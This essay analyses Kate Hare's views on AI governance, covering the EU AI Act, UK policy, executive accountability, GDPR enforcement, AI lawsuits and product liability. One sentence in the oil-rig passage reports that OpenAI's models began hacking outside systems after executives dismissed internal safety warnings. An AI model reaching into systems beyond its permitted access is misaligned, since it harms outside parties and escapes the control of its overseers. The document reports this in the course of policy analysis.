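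The EU has tried to combine the two approaches. Under the AI Act, legislators set the goals and companies help write the technical standards for meeting them. Meyers explains that a company that follows an official standard can presume it is complying with the law, but may choose another method. A code of practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models. This arrangement keeps much of the flexibility of a voluntary measure, but companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, must still obey the Act.

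### The oath and a culture of ethics

Although Hare criticizes voluntary measures, she does not expect law to be the main safeguard against harmful technology. She told Tarran that laws and regulations are "necessary" but "insufficient", mainly because they are slow. Legislators take years to pass a law and regulators take longer to enforce it, by which time the technology has changed. She said much the same about treaties and asked what happens when someone breaks one, a question that also applies to Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact. She thinks it is faster to stop people from building harmful things.

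Hare argues for what she calls a culture of technology ethics. Her main example, which came from a former colleague, is a North Sea oil rig, where even the most junior worker, on the first day of the job, must speak up about a hazard because everyone's life depends on it. Hare wants the same attitude throughout technology companies, from the board down, and among journalists, academics and the public. She told Breslin and Breslin that how to persuade colleagues depends on what motivates them. A cautious firm may respond to the risk of legal trouble, and an ambitious one to the chance of winning customers who care about ethics.

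She also describes technology ethics as a "wicked problem", a term the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber popularized in 1973. Such a problem has many causes, so no single measure will fix it, and any attempt may create new problems. Hare's other examples are climate change and pandemics, which people have to keep managing because they never solve them for good. The GDPR fits the description quite well, since it gave people more control over their data but seems to have discouraged new apps. Hare does not treat this as an excuse for doing nothing. The idea is a good argument for reviewing laws regularly, but it is little help in deciding which law to pass.

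In the 2025 interview, Hare also defended a version of the Hippocratic oath for technologists. She likes the oath "precisely because it isn't enforceable". Taking it would be part of joining a profession, and would remind people to avoid harm where they can and to choose carefully where they cannot. Abbas, Senges and Howard (2018), in *A Hippocratic Oath for Technologists*, similarly wanted technologists to think ahead about everyone their work affects, tell the truth about what a technology can do, and act responsibly. The surgeon Dana Suskind argued for an oath for AI engineers in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath* (2025).

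It is hard to see why an oath would work if principles and guidelines do not. One difference is that Hare objects to ethics committees as a replacement for law, but wants the oath as an addition to it. She also told Tarran that ethics fails when one team fills in a checklist and "everybody else gets a pass", whereas an oath would apply to each person. These differences make her position consistent, but they don't show that an oath changes what people do, and Hare said only that a change of culture "feels faster" to her.

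Hare's own examples suggest that professional ethics needs law behind it. The doctors, lawyers and accountants she mentioned can all lose the right to practise for serious misconduct. Most software engineers need no licence, and Hare does not want to introduce one. She traced the modern medical oath to the trial of Nazi doctors after the Second World War. Germany had issued official guidelines on consent to medical experiments in 1931, but they did not stop those doctors.

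The oil rig is a similar case. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to 167 deaths. Britain then made operators show in advance that their installations were safe, and Parliament passed a law to protect offshore safety representatives from retaliation. Workers in AI have less protection. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, employees did what Hare asks of them and it made no difference. The MPs' report lists weak protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in British law, and strengthening that protection would be a fairly easy way to support the culture Hare wants.

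## Who should answer for harm, and how

### Executives and everyone else

An employee who reports a danger needs someone senior to act on it, and Hare thinks senior people in technology have little personal reason to do so. She complained to Tarran in April 2023 that Sam Altman of OpenAI talked about being scared of his technology when he could instead slow down or open up the company's datasets and algorithms. She also doubted that Google's Sundar Pichai had considered what would happen to him personally if his company's technology caused terrible harm, because "we don't really penalise executives very often". She imagined that, at worst, he would retire to Hawaii with a large payoff.

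The following month, Fortune (2023) reported that both men were asking governments to regulate AI. That partly answers Hare, since such rules would bind their competitors too. The answer is less convincing from OpenAI, which, according to Time magazine, had lobbied to weaken parts of the draft AI Act.

Personal penalties already exist in British banking, where rules in force since 2016 make named senior managers answerable for the parts of the business they run. Two weeks before Tarran's interview came out, a regulator fined TSB bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The white paper proposed nothing similar for AI, and the AI Act's fines apply to organisations. A version of the banking rules could work for the few companies that develop the most capable models, where it should be easy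 to name the person who approves a release.

Hare told Tarran that responsibility runs from the chief executive and the board down to every employee, and includes investors. She called the people in charge of buying technology "really powerful". She told Breslin and Breslin that even the person who makes a chip should think about what the finished device will do.

One objection is that spreading responsibility this widely helps the powerful. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that moralising about individual use of AI deflects responsibility from corporations and governments. It discusses fans who attacked Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video. Hare largely avoids this mistake, because she starts at the top and mostly names people who build technology or pay for it. But she does not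 say how much responsibility each of them bears, and with so many people on the list, each can blame someone else.

### The Papon case

Hare's doctoral research, *Duty, death and the Republic* (Hare, 2008), dealt with an extreme form of this problem. It examined the career of Maurice Papon, who in 1942 became secretary-general of the prefecture of the Gironde, the regional administration in Bordeaux. Papon told Hare he was a loyal civil servant doing his duty. In 1998 a French court sentenced him to ten years for complicity in crimes against humanity. The court found that he had helped organise the arrest and deportation of Jews but acquitted him of complicity in their murder at Auschwitz, according to The New York Review of Books.

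*Memory on Trial in Contemporary France* quotes the historian François Bédarida, who blamed a bureaucratic logic that dilutes personal responsibility and makes acts seem meaningless to the people who carry them out. He wanted societies to define a "duty to disobey" certain orders. Hare similarly points out that engineers can contribute to serious harm through routine work and feel that the decision belonged to somebody else. She does not suggest that writing faulty software is comparable to deporting people.

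Hare also drew a lesson from the long delay before Papon's trial, telling Tarran that values change and that a later generation may judge today's technologists for what they failed to stop as well as what they did. She agreed with Tarran that people should record the harms they considered and explain their choices. The AI Act will require a limited version of this by making developers of high-risk systems keep their technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market.

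A later ruling in the Papon case helps answer the objection about individual blame. In 2002 France's highest administrative court ordered the state to pay half of the damages Papon owed, because the administration had also been at fault. Holding one official responsible did not excuse the institution, and the same can be true of an executive and a company.

### Developers and deployers

Hare does not use the AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" in her recorded interviews. She comes closest when she mentions the duties of a "data controller or processor" to Breslin and Breslin. In data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The table applies her account to the two regimes by inference.

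| Whom Hare holds responsible | EU AI Act | UK white paper |
|---|---|---|
| The company that builds the tool | Most of the high-risk duties, as provider | No new duties; existing law applies |
| The organisation that buys and uses it | Duties to oversee and monitor the tool, as deployer | No new duties; its sector regulator applies the principles |
| Executives and board members | No personal penalties | No new personal penalties |
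| Employees | No personal duties, but protection for those who report breaches | No new duties or protection |
| Investors | No duties | No duties |
| Makers of chips and other components | Suppliers to high-risk systems must give the provider necessary information | No new duties |

The Act therefore covers the companies in Hare's account fairly well but hardly covers the individuals. The white paper is much vaguer. In it, the government said it was too soon to decide how to divide liability along the supply chain, and that intervening early could do harm.

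Suppose an employer in London uses a tool that ranks women below equally qualified men. A rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim against the employer, who may know nothing about the training data. The employer can then try to recover any compensation it paid from the software company, if the contract allows it. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, a regulator in Paris could also punish the developer for failing to check its data.

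Technology companies accept shared responsibility in principle. Executives from Microsoft and Meta told a parliamentary session that responsibility should rest with whoever has real control, according to Okoone's *Global coordination is essential for effective AI governance and human rights protection*. This is sensible, but a developer can use it to argue that control passed to the customer at the sale. The AI Act limits that argument by giving developers duties that continue after the sale, such as monitoring how a high-risk system performs.

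### Whether regulators enforce the law

Legal duties matter little if regulators do not enforce them. Hare told Tarran no company had ever received the full fine under the GDPR. She also said the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was "famous for letting companies off the hook" by charging less than half the fine it first proposed.

A month later, in May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for unlawfully sending Facebook users' data to the United States. The fine was still the largest under the GDPR in 2026, according to the law firm CMS. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, had instructed the Irish regulator to impose it. The board considered the breach very serious and said the calculation should start at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023).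 The maximum was 4% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover, which the campaign group noyb put at more than €4 billion, Agence Europe reported. By that estimate, the fine was less than 30% of the maximum.

Hare's description of the ICO also fits its later record. In October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after hackers stole the personal information of 6.6 million people. The fine was 31% of the £45 million the ICO had proposed. It came to about £2 for each person affected, and none of it went to them. Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, against a target response time of one hour. ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) explains that the regulator took account of Capita's later security improvements and its support for the people affected. Capita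 also admitted liability and agreed not to appeal.

TikTok's case shows the value of avoiding an appeal. The ICO proposed a £27 million fine over the app's handling of children's data. It imposed £12.7 million in April 2023, after dropping a provisional finding about sensitive data, according to Wiggin's *Information Commissioner’s Office fines TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children’s personal data*. TikTok then argued that it was processing the data for artistic purposes, which would have restricted the ICO's powers (ICO, 2025). In *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), the Upper Tribunal rejected this argument and sent the remaining issues back to the lower tribunal. More than three years after the fine, no tribunal had decided whether TikTok's handling of the data broke the law.

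Regulators can reduce a fine for reasons other than weakness. They have to consider a company's response before making a final decision, and sometimes the company is right. If they always charged the maximum, they would also have nothing worse to threaten repeat offenders with. The ICO can still impose substantial fines. In 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million for processing children's data unlawfully, according to Shaw's *What the ICO’s decision to fine Reddit means for children’s privacy*.

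Delay is a stronger reason to agree with Hare. On 13 November 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine over Tinder's handling of users' requests for their data, almost seven years after opening the inquiry. Large fines are also rare. The regulator's *Annual Report 2025* lists about €531 million in fines for the year, including €530 million from a single penalty against TikTok. Courts also set some large fines aside. According to CMS, a Luxembourg court did so with Amazon's €746 million fine in March 2026 and sent the case back to the regulator.

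The AI Act may have the same problems and one of its own. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that it is uncertain how far the duty to report serious incidents with the riskiest general-purpose models extends, because that depends on a single definition. If developers read the definition narrowly, regulators may never hear of the incidents they are supposed to investigate.

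### Restricting the business

According to the Association of Nordic Engineers, Hare wants regulators to go beyond fines and impose restrictions that affect the business models of companies that behave unethically. A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense and carry on as before, but an order to stop a profitable practice would force it to change.

Italy tried this with ChatGPT, and the restriction had more effect than the later fine. At the end of March 2023, its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to the chatbot in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but GDPRLocal's *Top 5 GDPR Fines in 2026* (2026) lists the case among those reversed on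 appeal.

British regulators can do this under existing law. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to check staff attendance, but did not fine the company. Serco had bought the technology rather than built it, so the order also supports Hare's view that buyers are responsible for what they use.

Such orders do not always last. The 2023 Meta decision also required the company to bring its data transfers into line with the GDPR, which threatened Facebook's operations in Europe. Seven weeks later the EU approved a new legal framework for transfers to the United States, and Meta could continue. Restrictions can also leave customers with poor options. After pressure from the ICO, Meta began offering British users a paid, ad-free version of its services. The regulator said the company had "taken steps"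 to comply, but experts worried about people who could not afford to pay, Lexology reported.

Under the AI Act, national authorities can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system from the market, and the European Commission can do the same with a general-purpose model. The EU can therefore already apply Hare's remedy, if the authorities are willing to use it against a product that thousands of businesses depend on.

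### Lawsuits and existing law

In the same 2023 interview, Hare said she was "weirdly more optimistic" about landmark court cases than about regulation. A lawsuit has to establish who is responsible and what harm they did. It can also force a company to disclose how its algorithms work and what data it used, through the process American lawyers call discovery. She expected such cases to bring "more action" and more respect from companies that were used to lobbying legislators.

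Her first example was Brian Hood, a mayor in Victoria, Australia, who threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated a false claim that he went to prison over a bribery scandal he had in fact helped to expose. He had dropped the idea by early 2024 without filing a suit, because OpenAI had corrected the error and going to court would have been expensive. In May 2025 an American radio host, Mark Walters, lost a similar defamation case against OpenAI in Georgia, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

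Copyright, which Hare also mentioned, has been far more productive. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books without permission. Discovery worked as Hare had hoped and established that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each eligible book. This was slightly more than Meta's record GDPR fine at the exchange rate of the time, and it was for authors and publishers. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). The case took less than two years, much less time than the Irish inquiry into Tinder.

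But the settlement left Anthropic's business largely intact. The company had to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The agreement set no precedent. The most important ruling in the case, in June 2025, favoured developers by finding that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Authors also had an unusual advantage because American copyright law sets a minimum payment for each infringed work, so they did not have to prove how much money they had lost. People who suffer discrimination or false accusations from an AI system rarely have anything similar.

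Some cases do set a precedent, though it can take years. In September 2026 an American appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, The Rio Times reported. The cost of litigation favoured the rival, Thomson Reuters, a larger company that had sued in 2020, because ROSS could not afford it and closed the following year.

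Hare's point about existing law looks stronger than it did in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since used its ordinary powers against misleading claims about AI, for example in 2024 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, October 2026). It also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. That would be close to what Hare wants, but the FTC has not yet accused either company of breaking the law.

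The main weakness of lawsuits is that they come after the harm. Hare says she is "way more into prevention than cure", so it is a little odd that she puts so much faith in them. Lawsuits can still prevent harm if companies expect to lose and take precautions. That seems plausible for pirated books after a $1.5 billion settlement, and much less so for defamation. The threat of a lawsuit is no help with a catastrophe so large that the company responsible could never pay for the damage.

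### Rules on compensation

Legislators can make lawsuits easier to win, and the EU has partly done so. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases in which someone was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

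The revised Product Liability Directive did become law, and EU countries must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

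This is the closest European law comes to what Hare wanted when she asked whom she could hold liable. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic tool could claim under it. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data. Neither Hood nor a job applicant who suffered discrimination could use it. The abandoned proposal would have been most useful in cases like the applicant's.

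Britain has no equivalent. Its Consumer Protection Act dates from 1987, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that is not part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, began a review in 2025. Group claims are also harder to bring than in the United States. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, ruling that each person would have to show damage or distress. Capita's 6.6 million victims face the same obstacle. Hare's case for lawsuits is therefore weakest in Britain, where she lives, and a government that wanted to rely on existing law there would have to make that law easier for ordinary people to use.
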